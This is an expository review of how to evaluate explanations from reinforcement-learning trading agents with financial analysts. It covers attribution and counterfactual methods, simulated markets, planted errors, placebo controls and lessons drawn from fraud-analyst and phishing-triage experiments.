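# Testing explanations from reinforcement-learning trading systems on financial analysts

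## Reinforcement-learning trading agents, their explanations and the analyst's job

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The software tries an action, receives a numerical reward, and over many repetitions shifts towards the actions that raise the total reward over time. Researchers and some investment firms use RL to build systems, called agents, that decide how much of a portfolio to hold in each asset. Most agents contain a neural network, and nobody can tell from the network's parameters why it sold a particular stock, so developers add software that produces explanations. These explanations are meant for financial analysts, among others, who have to decide whether to let a trade go through. Controlled studies can test whether the explanations help analysts understand the agent, notice when something has gone wrong, decide in time, and trust the agent only when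 trust is warranted.

### How a portfolio agent reaches a decision

At each step, for instance once every trading day, the agent observes a state made up of recent prices, indicators such as volatility, and usually the portfolio's current holdings. It then outputs an action, either a list of trades or a set of portfolio weights (the fraction of the money in each asset). When the day ends, the agent receives a reward, typically the portfolio's return less trading costs or a penalty for risk. The policy is the agent's rule for turning states into actions, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward.

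Guan and Liu (2021), in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*, set this out for the thirty stocks of the Dow Jones index. Their state contains several indicators for each stock and an estimate of how the stocks' returns vary together. Their action is a vector of weights $w_t$, none of them negative, that sum to one. If $y_t$ is the vector of price ratios (each stock's closing price divided by its previous close), the reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth, $\ln(w_t^\top y_t)$. This leaves out trading costs, which a real fund has to pay. A fuller reward would look something like

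$$r_t = \ln(w_t^\top y_t) - c\sum_i |w_{t,i}-h_{t,i}| - \lambda\, w_t^\top \Sigma_t w_t$$

where $h_t$ is the vector of weights just before trading, $c$ is the cost per unit traded, $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance matrix of returns, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily risk counts.

Training does not aim at a single day's reward. De-la-Rica-Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2025), in *Explainable post hoc portfolio management financial policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning agent*, give the usual target, the expected value of the discounted sum

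$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

over the $K$ steps that remain. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With daily steps and $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward twenty days away still counts for about 82% of its value. They trained their agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a popular algorithm that limits how far any one update can move the policy.

Suppose a $100 million fund holds 12% of its money in one stock, Alder. On Tuesday morning the state shows that Alder has fallen 6% in ten days and that its annualised volatility has risen from 22% to 35%. The policy outputs a new weight of 7%, so the fund must sell $5 million of Alder. Trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, which comes to $5,000, or half a basis point of the fund (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The proceeds go into cash.

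A plain forecast would be easier to explain. If a model had predicted that Alder would lose 1% in the coming week, an analyst could ask which inputs lowered the prediction and check it a week later. But a forecast still has to be turned into a trade, and *Reinforcement Learning Applied to Trading Systems* (2022), a survey, cites evidence that transaction costs alone can noticeably cut the profits of systems that trade on forecasts. RL avoids this step by learning the trades directly, but as a result the cut to 7% has causes that no single prediction captures. The cut may make sense only because of later rewards, for instance because selling now avoids a larger sale next week. It also depends on what the fund already owned. Had the fund held 6% of Alder that morning, the same agent with the same market data might have done nothing, because the gain from moving up to 7% would not have covered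 the cost of buying. The analyst also has no known correct trade to compare the cut with. Even if Alder rises on Wednesday, the cut may still have been sensible given the risk.

Simplified research agents avoid much of this difficulty. In Guan and Liu's set-up, trades cost nothing and do not move the market, because the prices come from historical records. Today's weights therefore have no effect on tomorrow's state, every action leads to the same expected future, and the best action is the one with the highest expected reward for the coming day. A method that explains such an agent well may still fail on an agent that pays trading costs.

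### Five explanations of one trade

*Explainable AI in Finance* (Wilson, 2025), a report for the CFA Institute, distinguishes models that people can read directly, such as small decision trees, from models that need a second piece of software to explain them after the fact. Agents with neural networks are mostly in the second group. The Alder trade below and all its figures are invented.

A feature attribution scores each input's contribution to the output. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates these scores using the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, so that they add up to the difference between this output and the agent's average output. For Alder, the average weight might be 10%, with −2.4 points for higher volatility, −1.3 for the ten-day fall, −0.4 for a weak index and +1.1 for the current holding, which comes to 7%. The scores explain the difference between 7% and the average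 of 10%, but an analyst on Tuesday morning is more likely to wonder why the weight dropped from 12%, and could easily misread the scores as explaining that drop.

Integrated gradients, another attribution method, starts from a baseline input $x'$ (often all zeros), moves in small steps to the actual input $x$, and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds to each feature along the way:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + z(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,dz$$

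The choice of $F$ can change which features appear important. Guan and Liu apply the method to the agent's expected future reward, while de-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues apply SHAP to the portfolio weight. A feature could strongly affect expected reward but barely affect how much Alder the fund holds.

A surrogate tree is a small decision tree that a developer fits to a record of the agent's past states and actions. Its rule for Tuesday might be to hold 7% if volatility exceeds 30% and the ten-day return is negative. The rule is easy to follow, but it describes the tree, which only imitates the agent. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes or does. If the tree comes within one point of the agent's weight on 88% of days, the analyst cannot tell from the rule alone whether Tuesday is among the other 12%.

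Reward decomposition splits the expected reward of each possible action into its parts. It requires some foresight from the developer, who has to train a separate estimate for every part of the reward. González Cortés, Onieva and colleagues (2024), in *Portfolio construction using explainable reinforcement learning*, accordingly class it with methods that learn the explanation alongside the policy. For Alder it might look like this:

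| Expected discounted reward (invented, in basis points of the fund) | Keep 12% | Cut to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| Return | +18.0 | +14.0 |
| Risk penalty | −11.0 | −5.0 |
| Trading cost | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | +7.0 | +8.5 |

The cut lowers the expected return. The agent sells Alder because of the risk, even though it still estimates a positive return for the stock. Nobody could have learned this from the attribution scores, because a negative score for the ten-day fall looks very much like a bearish forecast.

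A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the agent to act otherwise. For example, the agent would have kept the 12% had Alder's volatility stayed below 27%. This addresses the drop from 12%, but it changes volatility alone, and market inputs move together. In training, the agent may hardly ever have encountered a stock that fell 6% in ten days without becoming more volatile. Different volatility last week would probably also have changed the agent's trades, and therefore its holdings by Tuesday. Counterfactuals can also be slow to compute. A bank developer whom Evite, Svetlova and Bucur interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) described them as "a very expensive search if it's a big model".

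Last, software can write a narrative, often by passing attribution scores to a large language model: "The agent reduced Alder because volatility has risen and recent performance has weakened." This sentence is consistent with the scores, but most readers would still conclude that the agent expects Alder to fall. Evite and colleagues interviewed someone at an AI vendor who said they use language models to make SHAP values easier to understand. An executive at a different vendor warned that the resulting text may bear little relation to the actual input, and insisted on constant manual checks.

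None of this is specific to finance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2020 attribution method for agents, a 2019 method for learning a policy as a decision tree and a 2024 counterfactual explainer. As Wilson points out, different methods can also give different explanations of the same decision, so a finding about one kind of explanation can't be assumed to hold for the others without testing.

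### What analysts do with the output

The analyst who receives the proposed sale of Alder can approve it, override it and keep the 12%, halt the agent, or write the decision up for a risk committee, a client or a regulator. Each choice requires different information. To override the sale, the analyst needs a reason to think this trade is mistaken, such as knowing that the price swings come from a takeover rumour that the agent's inputs do not cover. To halt the agent, the analyst needs a sign that it should not be trading at all, for example that the data feed has broken and Alder's true volatility is still 22%. In that case, a perfectly faithful attribution would give volatility the same large score, because the agent did use the wrong number, and the analyst would catch the fault only by checking the input itself.

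According to Wilson, traders, investment analysts and portfolio managers need to understand why a model recommends buying or selling, how economic and financial indicators influence its trading decisions, and what risks those decisions create for the portfolio. For high-frequency trading, they also need models that are both fast and interpretable. Wilson recommends visual and feature-attribution explanations for this group, matching these needs to job responsibilities but not testing them on traders. In a 2024 CFA Institute study, investment professionals named opacity as the second-biggest obstacle to wider use of AI in their organisations.

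Wilson also describes a platform built by State Super, an Australian pension trustee with more than 80,000 members and $37 billion in assets. The platform includes RL and informs decisions on country allocations and currency pairs. Its main users, portfolio analysts and investment managers, see a heatmap of how heavily the model weighs each valuation measure from month to month, and a chart that breaks the model's exposure to each stock index into feature contributions. When the model behaves inconsistently and nobody can find a plausible economic reason, the team holds a review. The chief investment officer calls the last stage a "sanity test".

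This routine is sensible, but it might lead staff to reject a genuine discovery or accept a fault that has a plausible explanation. State Super wanted a model that could find relationships its staff had missed, yet the staff judge the output by whether it makes economic sense to them. Wilson raises a related worry, that people accept explanations which fit what they already believe. The case study reports greater trust inside the fund, but not how many faults were caught or missed.

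Evite and colleagues' study is closer to the daily work of finance staff. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed twenty professionals from banks, AI vendors, consultancies and an electronic-money firm, mostly in Europe. They asked each to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, using the rankings to start conversation rather than for statistical analysis. Most interviewees treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions for even discussing a system. Ease of understanding then decided whether anyone adopted it.

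Several of the twenty interviewees found SHAP unintuitive. One bank developer had shown SHAP plots for a credit-scoring model to a business team that was used to regression coefficients, and the team could not follow them. He then sorted the effects by hand into linear, inverse and complex ones. This casts some doubt on Wilson's recommendation of feature attribution for traders and analysts, although a quantitative analyst may not have the same trouble with a plot as a credit team. The paper lists none of the interviewees as a trader or portfolio manager. Their remarks on speed also reveal little about an analyst with a minute to rule on a trade, since they concerned crime investigators who must clear cases in one to three days and a tool that nobody would use if it took an hour.

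### How researchers have judged the explanations

In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed dividing evaluation methods into three levels, a division Evite and colleagues also cite. A functionally grounded evaluation computes measures such as fidelity and involves no users. A human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting an agent's next move in a game. An application-grounded evaluation tests practitioners on their real task, which here means analysts ruling on an agent's trades. Recruiting analysts costs far more than running a script, which has probably shaped much of the research so far.

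Almost all technical work on explaining RL portfolios uses functionally grounded evaluation, and some of it evaluates the agent more than the explanation. Guan and Liu fit a linear model using actual future stock returns and take its coefficients as reference weights for the features. They then correlate these with the agent's feature weights, computed with integrated gradients. On Dow Jones data from January 2009 to September 2021, they report that the agent had stronger multi-step prediction power than conventional machine-learning methods. A high correlation means that the agent relies on the features that are important in hindsight, but it doesn't measure whether people can understand the feature weights.

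González Cortés and colleagues trained an agent in a simulation of the French CAC-40 index. Its network includes attention layers, whose weights show which inputs count most. The result they report is again about returns, with the agent beating an equally weighted portfolio on data it had not seen. They had found no earlier paper on explaining RL for portfolio construction. De-la-Rica-Escudero and colleagues counted four, from 2019 to 2021, and their account mentions no test with users. The literature is evidently small, and researchers do not always know of one another's work.

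The PPO study comes closest to the analyst's situation, because it explains individual decisions during the trading period. It first appeared as a preprint by de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), which describes the experiment in full. They trained the agent on data from 2015 to 2017 and let it trade from 2017 to 2018, with five stocks (Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony) and cash. The state consisted of 20 price features, four per stock, so it left out the agent's own holdings. In one decision, the agent put 21% of the portfolio into Apple. LIME, a method that fits a simple model around a single output, attributed much of that decision to the previous day's high for Visa and close for Alibaba, and it is not obvious how an analyst should use that explanation.

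De la Rica Escudero and colleagues answer with an imagined investor, who is puzzled to see that Alibaba's opening price raised the Apple weight, then remembers good news about Alibaba that had lifted the whole technology sector, and feels reassured. That reassurance comes entirely from the investor's memory. If the score had been negative, the same investor could have remembered money flowing out of Apple and into Alibaba, and felt just as reassured. No real investors took part, and the preprint's conclusion lists studies of how they interpret and react to the explanations as future work.

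Researchers have tested explanations from RL agents outside finance. *Why? Why not? When?* (2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a visual interface that lets users query an agent about its actions. In an evaluation on three domains, including taxi navigation and drug recommendations for HIV patients, PolicyExplainer improved trust and understanding more than text explanations did.

No published experiment appears to have shown practising financial analysts an RL trading agent and objectively measured what they understood, which anomalies they caught and how long they took. Evite and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which SHAP raised finance managers' trust, but trust can rise without any gain in understanding. The nearest other evidence comes from a 2026 study in Malta of explanations for RL trading, from an experiment with fraud analysts, and from lay people who traded with other kinds of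 model or watched agents play games.

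## Designing the trading task and the comparison groups

An experiment on explanations has to simulate the analyst's job, and design choices that look minor can change the result. Researchers ran two experiments with the same three fraud analysts, who reviewed payments for the same online retailer. The analysts became less accurate when they saw a model's risk score in one experiment and more accurate in the other. The experiments differed in how common fraud was, what the analysts could do with a doubtful payment, and how the researchers scored the decisions. A trading study involves all of these choices and must also provide a market for the analysts to trade in.

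### The market

The experimenter can replay historical prices or generate synthetic ones. Replayed prices contain the jumps and odd correlations of a real market, but participants may recognise a famous crash and remember what came next. Replayed prices also show only one of the paths the market could have taken. If Alder, the stock in the invented example above, rose on the Wednesday after the proposed sale, the experimenter cannot rerun that day repeatedly to learn how often it would have risen. In a synthetic market, the experimenter writes the rules that generate prices and can work out the odds behind every decision.

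Cipriani, De Filippis and colleagues (2020), in *Trading by Professional Traders*, tested 56 traders and portfolio managers in London in a synthetic market, with no AI involved. The asset paid a dividend of 50 or 150, with equal probability, in each of ten periods and was worthless afterwards. Its value was therefore the current dividend plus 100 for each later period. Each session had eight traders, who each received a private hint about the current dividend (six of the eight hints were correct). Because the experimenters knew the true value, they could measure how far prices differed from it without relying on traders' profits. The average difference was about 22%.

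A portfolio agent needs a richer market, with several stocks that move together and volatility that rises and falls. An experimenter can fit a simulation of this market to historical data and give the stocks invented names. However, participants' real expertise may count against them. For example, an analyst who expects a rebound after a sharp fall will look mistaken if the simulation doesn't include rebounds.

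Each decision also changes what an analyst's fund holds, which makes analysts harder to compare. If one analyst overrides the sale of Alder and another approves it, their funds hold different amounts on Wednesday, and the agent will propose different trades. After twenty decisions, the two analysts are hardly doing the same task. The simplest remedy is to present each decision as a separate case with fixed holdings, so that all analysts judge the same cases. Separate cases leave out dealing with the consequences of an override, which is part of the job, but a longer study could add a few continuous runs to cover it.

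### Scripted decisions with planted errors

A live agent makes mistakes at unpredictable times, and a good one may make none during a two-hour session. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft product that sorts emails reported as suspicious and writes a short justification for each verdict. The agent made no mistakes on his collection of 93 emails, so to measure how people react to mistakes, he created some by reversing the verdict and using the justification from a similar email. For example, he paired a malicious email impersonating Microsoft 365 with the justification for a harmless email from Microsoft 365. Each of his 167 professional security analysts then worked through 25 emails, including one malicious email marked as harmless and one false alarm.

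The borrowed justifications matter because a wrong decision can come with a persuasive explanation. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), on language-model agents that review payments, warns designers not to treat a written rationale as a proxy for the quality of a decision. A trading study can produce such cases without borrowed justifications. The experimenter corrupts an input, such as Alder's volatility, runs the trained agent and the explanation software on the corrupted data, and saves the output. The decision is then wrong, the explanation is the one an analyst would really have seen, and every participant gets the same decision and explanation.

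Bono's two kinds of error had very different effects. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for the control group. The two groups did about equally badly on false alarms (54% and 48%). The trading equivalent of a wrongly cleared email is a stock that the agent keeps when it should sell. A simulation that shows analysts only proposed trades would not test this kind of error, so the agent should propose no trade in some cases.

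Realistic error rates make the experiment slow because analysts see few errors. If the agent is wrong in 4% of cases, an analyst who judges 50 cases will see about two errors. The experimenter could make half the decisions wrong, but then analysts could reasonably distrust everything, and the results would reveal little about an agent that is usually right. Bono compromised by raising the share of malicious emails to 20%, from about 12% in his emails from live operations. He set the agent's accuracy close to Microsoft's internal measurements, and told the analysts who saw its verdicts that "malicious" was right 80% of the time and "not malicious" 95% of the time. Participants therefore didn't have to work out how accurate the agent was, but a firm with a new trading agent may have no such figures to give its staff.

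### Choices and pay

Participants should be able to approve a proposed trade, override it or escalate it to a senior colleague, as they can at work. An unsure analyst who can't escalate has to guess, and the experimenter can't tell that guess from a confident decision. But escalation needs a penalty, or cautious participants will escalate everything. In the later of the two fraud experiments, each escalation carried a ten-minute penalty.

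Pay should depend on results, because a participant with nothing at stake may simply approve everything. Bono paid a fixed fee plus a bonus that depended on how fast and how accurate each analyst was relative to the others. Catching a malicious email earned four points and clearing a harmless one earned one point, because missed attacks do far more harm than false alarms. The London traders earned between £121 and £401 from their trading game, with an average of £235. Paying for trading profits suited that study, which was about market prices, but it would be a poor way to judge how well analysts supervise an agent.

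### Sound decisions and lucky ones

Profit does not account for risk. In the reward table for Alder, the cut to 7% earned a higher reward only because it reduced risk, so over many repetitions, analysts judged on profit would score lower for approving it.

Profit is also mostly noise over short periods. The decision concerned 5% of the fund. At an annualised volatility of 35%, Alder moves by about 2.2% on a typical day, which changes the value of that 5% by about 11 basis points of the fund. The two options in the table differed by only 1.5 basis points.

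In a synthetic market, the experimenter can score a decision before the outcome is drawn. The simulator runs forward several thousand times from the same starting state under each option, and the average reward is that option's value. An analyst's score, often called regret, is the value of the best option minus the value of the one they chose. In the earlier case of the broken data feed, Alder's true volatility was still 22%. If the risk penalties shrink in proportion to the variance, the total for keeping 12% becomes 13.7 basis points and the total for cutting becomes 11.5, so overriding the sale is the better decision. An analyst who approves the sale gives up about 2 basis points in expectation, even if Alder then crashes on Wednesday and the sale avoids a loss.

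This scoring is fair only if the analyst could have noticed the fault, for example from a price chart that was too calm for a volatility of 35%. If the screen contained no such clue, approving the sale was a sound decision based on bad data. The experimenter therefore has to include a clue along with the error, and should calculate values from what the screen showed.

Luck also makes profit very expensive as a form of evidence. Suppose the experimenter wants to know whether an analyst is right 55% of the time or is merely guessing. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists), the number of independent trials needed is roughly

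$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

With $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.55$, the required number of trials is $(0.980+0.418)^2/0.05^2$, or about 780. At one decision per trading day, that would take more than three years. Comparing two groups of analysts, one right 50% of the time and the other 55%, would take almost 1,600 trials in each group. Decisions by the same analyst are also not fully independent, which usually raises the number of trials needed.

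A good analyst could easily score only five points above chance when judged by profit. Suppose the better of two options ends the day ahead 58% of the time, and a skilled analyst picks it in 80% of cases. The analyst will come out ahead on $0.8 \times 0.58 + 0.2 \times 0.42$, or about 55%, of days, while somebody flipping a coin will come out ahead on 50%. Telling them apart by outcomes takes those 780 trials. If the experimenter instead records which option each person picked, about 20 trials are enough, because the comparison is then between 80% and 50%.

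### Four groups

To measure what an explanation adds, a study needs at least four groups, all given the same market data. The first sees only the data, the second also sees the agent's proposed action, the third sees the data, the action and an explanation, and the fourth sees the data, the action and a placebo explanation. A placebo explanation looks like a real one but has random or irrelevant content, such as attribution bars attached to randomly chosen inputs.

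| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Action against data only | The effect of seeing what the agent wants to do |
| Explanation against action | The whole effect of adding an explanation |
| Placebo against action | The effect of having an extra panel to look at |
| Explanation against placebo | The effect of what the explanation contains |

The agent should also run for the data-only group, with its proposals recorded but hidden from the analysts, so that the experimenter can compare the groups on the cases where the agent was wrong.

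Leaving out a group can make the result impossible to interpret. Bono had a control group, a group whose emails the agent had secretly sorted with the suspicious ones first, and a group that also saw the agent's verdicts and justifications. He credits 83% of the gain in malicious emails found per minute to sorting the queue and removing the apparently harmless emails, and 17% to the verdicts and justifications. No group saw the verdicts without the justifications, so the verdicts alone may account for all of the 17%. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

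Analysts assigned to the explanation group may not read the explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) compared three explanation formats with no explanation in an online experiment, and participants spent anywhere from one second to several minutes on the data and the AI's suggestions. A trading study should record when each analyst opens an explanation and how long it stays open. The main comparison should still include analysts who don't read the explanations, because careful people probably read more, and dropping careless people from only the explanation group would make the explanations look better than they are.

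People change as they get used to an algorithm, which complicates putting every analyst through every condition to make up for having few analysts. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 papers or trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with this. They distinguish the immediate effect of receiving help for the first time from the habituation effect, the further change once the person has had help all along. The two add up to the global effect of always having help compared with never having it. They also define a skilling effect, the difference between people who have just lost the help and people who never had it. An explanation might have a positive immediate effect because analysts study it closely at first, and a negative habituation effect because they later approve trades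 at a glance.

Switching the help on and off at random from one decision to the next mixes these effects. Wang and Baiocchi show that this biases the estimate when people grow too trusting, tire of alerts or gradually learn when to rely on the algorithm. They propose that some participants always have help, some never have it, and the rest gain or lose it at staggered times. With a small sample, this leaves few people in each group, so a study with thirty analysts might do better to keep each of them in one group throughout and accept that it can only measure the global effect.

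### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the earlier fraud experiment. Most of them worked for Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Three professional analysts accepted or declined real online payments that were hard for a random forest to classify. A random forest is a model made up of many decision trees. The researchers had selected the payments so that half were fraudulent. The analysts reviewed 200 payments with only the transaction data, 200 with the model's score added, and then 300 more for each of three feature-attribution methods: SHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, which was made for tree models.

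With data only, the analysts were right 62.0% of the time and took 59.5 seconds per payment. With the score, they took 44.6 seconds, but their accuracy fell to 51.0%, about the same as guessing. With explanations as well, accuracy was between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (first posted in 2022, published in 2024), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment more realistically. They used the same three analysts and the same retailer's model, but with payments new to the analysts. They kept the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts escalate, and used 500 payments in each of seven conditions. Two conditions were placebos, one showing randomly picked features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds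 in the payment's timestamp. Every explanation listed six features, in red if they pushed the score towards fraud and in green if they pushed it away.

They also replaced accuracy as the main measure with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. An order brings in its own value and, by their estimate, three times as much in future business. Blocking a legitimate order has a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the future business, so a blocked order of $100 costs $80 on average. They estimated that approving a fraudulent order of $100 costs $300. With these values,

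$$\text{PDR} = \frac{0.8\,V_{\text{blocked}} + 3\,V_{\text{missed}}}{4\,V_{\text{legitimate}}}$$

where $V_{\text{blocked}}$ is the total value of the legitimate orders that the analysts blocked, $V_{\text{missed}}$ the value of the frauds they approved, and $V_{\text{legitimate}}$ the value of all legitimate orders. Other plausible settings did not change the findings.

The published mean times include both the time analysts spent on each payment and 600 seconds that Amarasinghe and colleagues added for each escalation. They assumed that a senior colleague would reach the right answer on every escalated payment. Subtracting 600 seconds times the escalation rate from a published mean gives the mean time analysts spent on a payment.

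| Condition | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Escalated | Mean time | Escalation part | Handling part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 s | 35.4 s | 43.8 s |
| Model score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 2.2% | 51.3 s | 13.2 s | 38.1 s |
| Score and TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 3.2% | 67.3 s | 19.2 s | 48.1 s |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 2.8% | 65.6 s | 16.8 s | 48.8 s |
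| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 2.6% | 57.7 s | 15.6 s | 42.1 s |
| Score and random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 s | 7.2 s | 49.1 s |
| Score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 1.6% | 62.2 s | 9.6 s | 52.6 s |

The score raised accuracy by almost six points but did not detectably improve dollar regret. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of frauds (49% in both conditions), and missing a fraud costs more than blocking a legitimate order. Accuracy is also a weak measure here because, at a fraud rate of 15%, approving every payment would be correct 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition.

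None of the explanation methods improved dollar regret, accuracy or the escalation rate over the score alone. TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for tree models, added 16 seconds to the mean time and TreeInterpreter added 14, both statistically significant increases. The placebos did about as well as the real explanations on regret and accuracy, so there is no sign that the content of the explanations helped.

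Of the 28 seconds that analysts saved with the score, 22 came from fewer escalations, and only about 6 came from handling each payment faster. If a senior review took five minutes instead of ten, the saving would shrink to 17 seconds. TreeSHAP added 10 seconds of handling, but random features added 11 and irrelevant ones 14 or 15, so the analysts apparently spent the extra time looking at the panel whatever it contained. Amarasinghe and colleagues note that TreeSHAP slowed the analysts more than random features did, and suggest that the analysts may have learned to ignore unhelpful explanations by the end of the experiment, when the placebos appeared. The handling times do not support this, because they were highest for the two placebos, and the whole gap between TreeSHAP and random features comes from escalations. These differences in handling time are calculated from rounded averages, though,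 and nobody has tested them for significance.

The analysts' confidence rose even when their performance did not. After each decision they rated how sure they were, and the share of "I'm sure" answers rose from 12% with data only to 24% with the score, then by more than ten further percentage points with the real explanations. With the placebos, it fell back to about the level of the score alone. The analysts evidently noticed that the placebos were poor, since they rated their information as worse than when they had no explanation, but their decisions hardly changed. Self-reports alone would have suggested that the explanations worked.

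### How far the fraud results carry over

The difference in fraud rates explains only part of the disagreement between the two experiments. If the analysts in the earlier experiment had caught the same share of frauds and wrongly blocked the same share of legitimate orders at a fraud rate of 15%, their accuracy would have been about 77% with data only and 72% with the score. The first figure is close to the 76.6% in the later experiment, so the fraud rates can account for the difference in overall accuracy. But the score would still have lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment and raised it in the later one. Practice and the option to escalate may have contributed to that difference. The fall in the earlier experiment could also be due to chance. It was measured on 200 payments per condition and had a p-value of 0.08, which Jesus and colleagues counted as significant because they had set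 a 10% threshold. The results for explanations conflict less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest, because they describe the earlier study as having found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations, which it did not report.

Three analysts are very few, even if they were all the analysts available for this work. Amarasinghe and colleagues fitted regressions that allowed for differences between the three and found the same effects on time, but this can't show how other analysts would behave. Each condition had 500 payments, of which only about 75 were fraudulent. The analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score and 38% with TreeSHAP. With so few frauds, that gap could be due to chance or to a real and costly harm. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that these explanations helped much, but it is much weaker evidence that they were harmless.

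The order of the conditions is a more serious problem. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, but every analyst worked with data only, then with the score, then with the explanations. Any improvement from practice would therefore be credited to the score. Practice may also explain some of the rise in confidence, although confidence fell under the placebos at the end, so the rise wasn't all due to the passage of time. The analysts also received no feedback on their decisions, and said in interviews that feedback was important to how they normally learn at work. They wanted to know how the highlighted features had corresponded to past decisions, but none of the explanations included this.

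Finally, the model classified payments as fraudulent or legitimate, and the retailer usually finds out which they were, whereas a trade never gets such a label. An explanation might be more useful for a trading agent, because the analyst has more to work out, or less useful, because six coloured features leave out the trading costs and future trades behind the decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues tested only feature attribution, so their results don't show whether a reward decomposition or a counterfactual would have helped the analysts.

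## Recruiting analysts and allowing for expertise

The fraud experiments used the three analysts who were available. A trading study has more people to choose from, and their backgrounds affect how they respond to explanations. Some have traded for twenty years but never trained a model, while others build models but have never managed money. Researchers often recruit mixed groups without examining these differences. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 25 papers whose participants varied in domain experience, but only five analysed how the variation affected other results.

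### Finance, machine learning and the agent itself

An analyst who knows finance can judge whether selling Alder makes sense. One who knows machine learning is less likely to mistake an attribution score for a price forecast. Someone who has used this agent for a year may have noticed that it sells too much whenever volatility jumps. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, ask researchers to report participants' knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI separately. Their list leaves out familiarity with the system being tested. If all the participants come from one firm, researchers can easily confuse this familiarity with financial expertise, because the longest-serving staff have probably also used the agent longest.

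Job titles are a poor guide for recruiting because two portfolio analysts may do quite different work. One may approve trades every morning while the other writes quarterly reports for clients. When Cipriani and colleagues recruited professionals in London, they accepted people without the title of trader or portfolio manager if they did similar work. The recruits had between 1.5 and 21 years of experience in the job. They kept prices fairly close to the asset's true value, whereas an earlier experiment that Cipriani and colleagues cite, by Weitzel and colleagues, found price bubbles among financial professionals in general. The experiments also differed in other ways, so the choice of recruits may not fully explain the different results.

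Professionals can also do badly at an experimenter's version of their job without realizing it. In the first of two experiments in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, 149 German real-estate agents predicted the listing prices of apartments from eight features. Those who saw no explanation of the AI expected to get 54% of prices right to within 10%, but got only 11% right. A study therefore needs to measure expertise by more than years of experience or a self-rating. The table gives invented examples of what an experimenter could ask and observe.

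| Expertise | Background | Test question | Practice trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Years spent making or approving trades | Why might a fund sell a stock that it expects to rise? | Quality of decisions without the agent |
| Machine learning | Models built or used at work | Does a negative score for volatility mean that the agent expects a loss? | Reading a sample explanation of an unrelated model |
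| This agent | Months of use and decisions reviewed | Does the agent receive company news? | Predicting the agent's trades |

The experimenter should take these measurements before showing any explanation from the study, because an explanation can teach people the answers. A general ability test would be a poor substitute. In Cipriani and colleagues' experiment, students did as well as traders on a test of cognitive reflection and slightly better on an IQ test, but traded at prices much further from the true value.

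Practice trials can also familiarize newcomers somewhat with the agent, but the order of the cases can affect their trust. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), participants reviewed an image classifier with fixed accuracy that made its errors either early or late. Early errors gave domain experts a bad first impression, which lowered their trust as they continued. All analysts should therefore practise on the same cases, with the agent's mistakes in the same places.

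### How expertise changes the effect of an explanation

Experts may already know the information in an explanation. If a trader can see from the price chart that Alder has become volatile, an attribution panel with volatility at the top adds nothing, and the study will show no benefit even though the panel is accurate and readable. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that domain experts rely less on explanations of single decisions and more on explanations of how the model works overall, although they cite only one study for this.

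*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) has more direct evidence from lay people, who answered questions with a language model's help and varied in how familiar they were with each question. The effect of explanations differed with familiarity, which an average over all participants would have hidden. People who knew how to solve a problem could check the answer without an explanation. Those with no idea how to solve it performed much better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. Among people with some familiarity, arguments for and against the answer worked best, and a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful.

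Experts may also reject a correct explanation because it contradicts their theory. An analyst who believes that sharp falls usually reverse could dismiss the agent's reasons for selling Alder, while a student with no theory accepts them. The student will look like the better supervisor if the agent is right, and the analyst will if the experimenter has planted an error. The comparison between experts and students can therefore depend on how many errors the experimenter planted.

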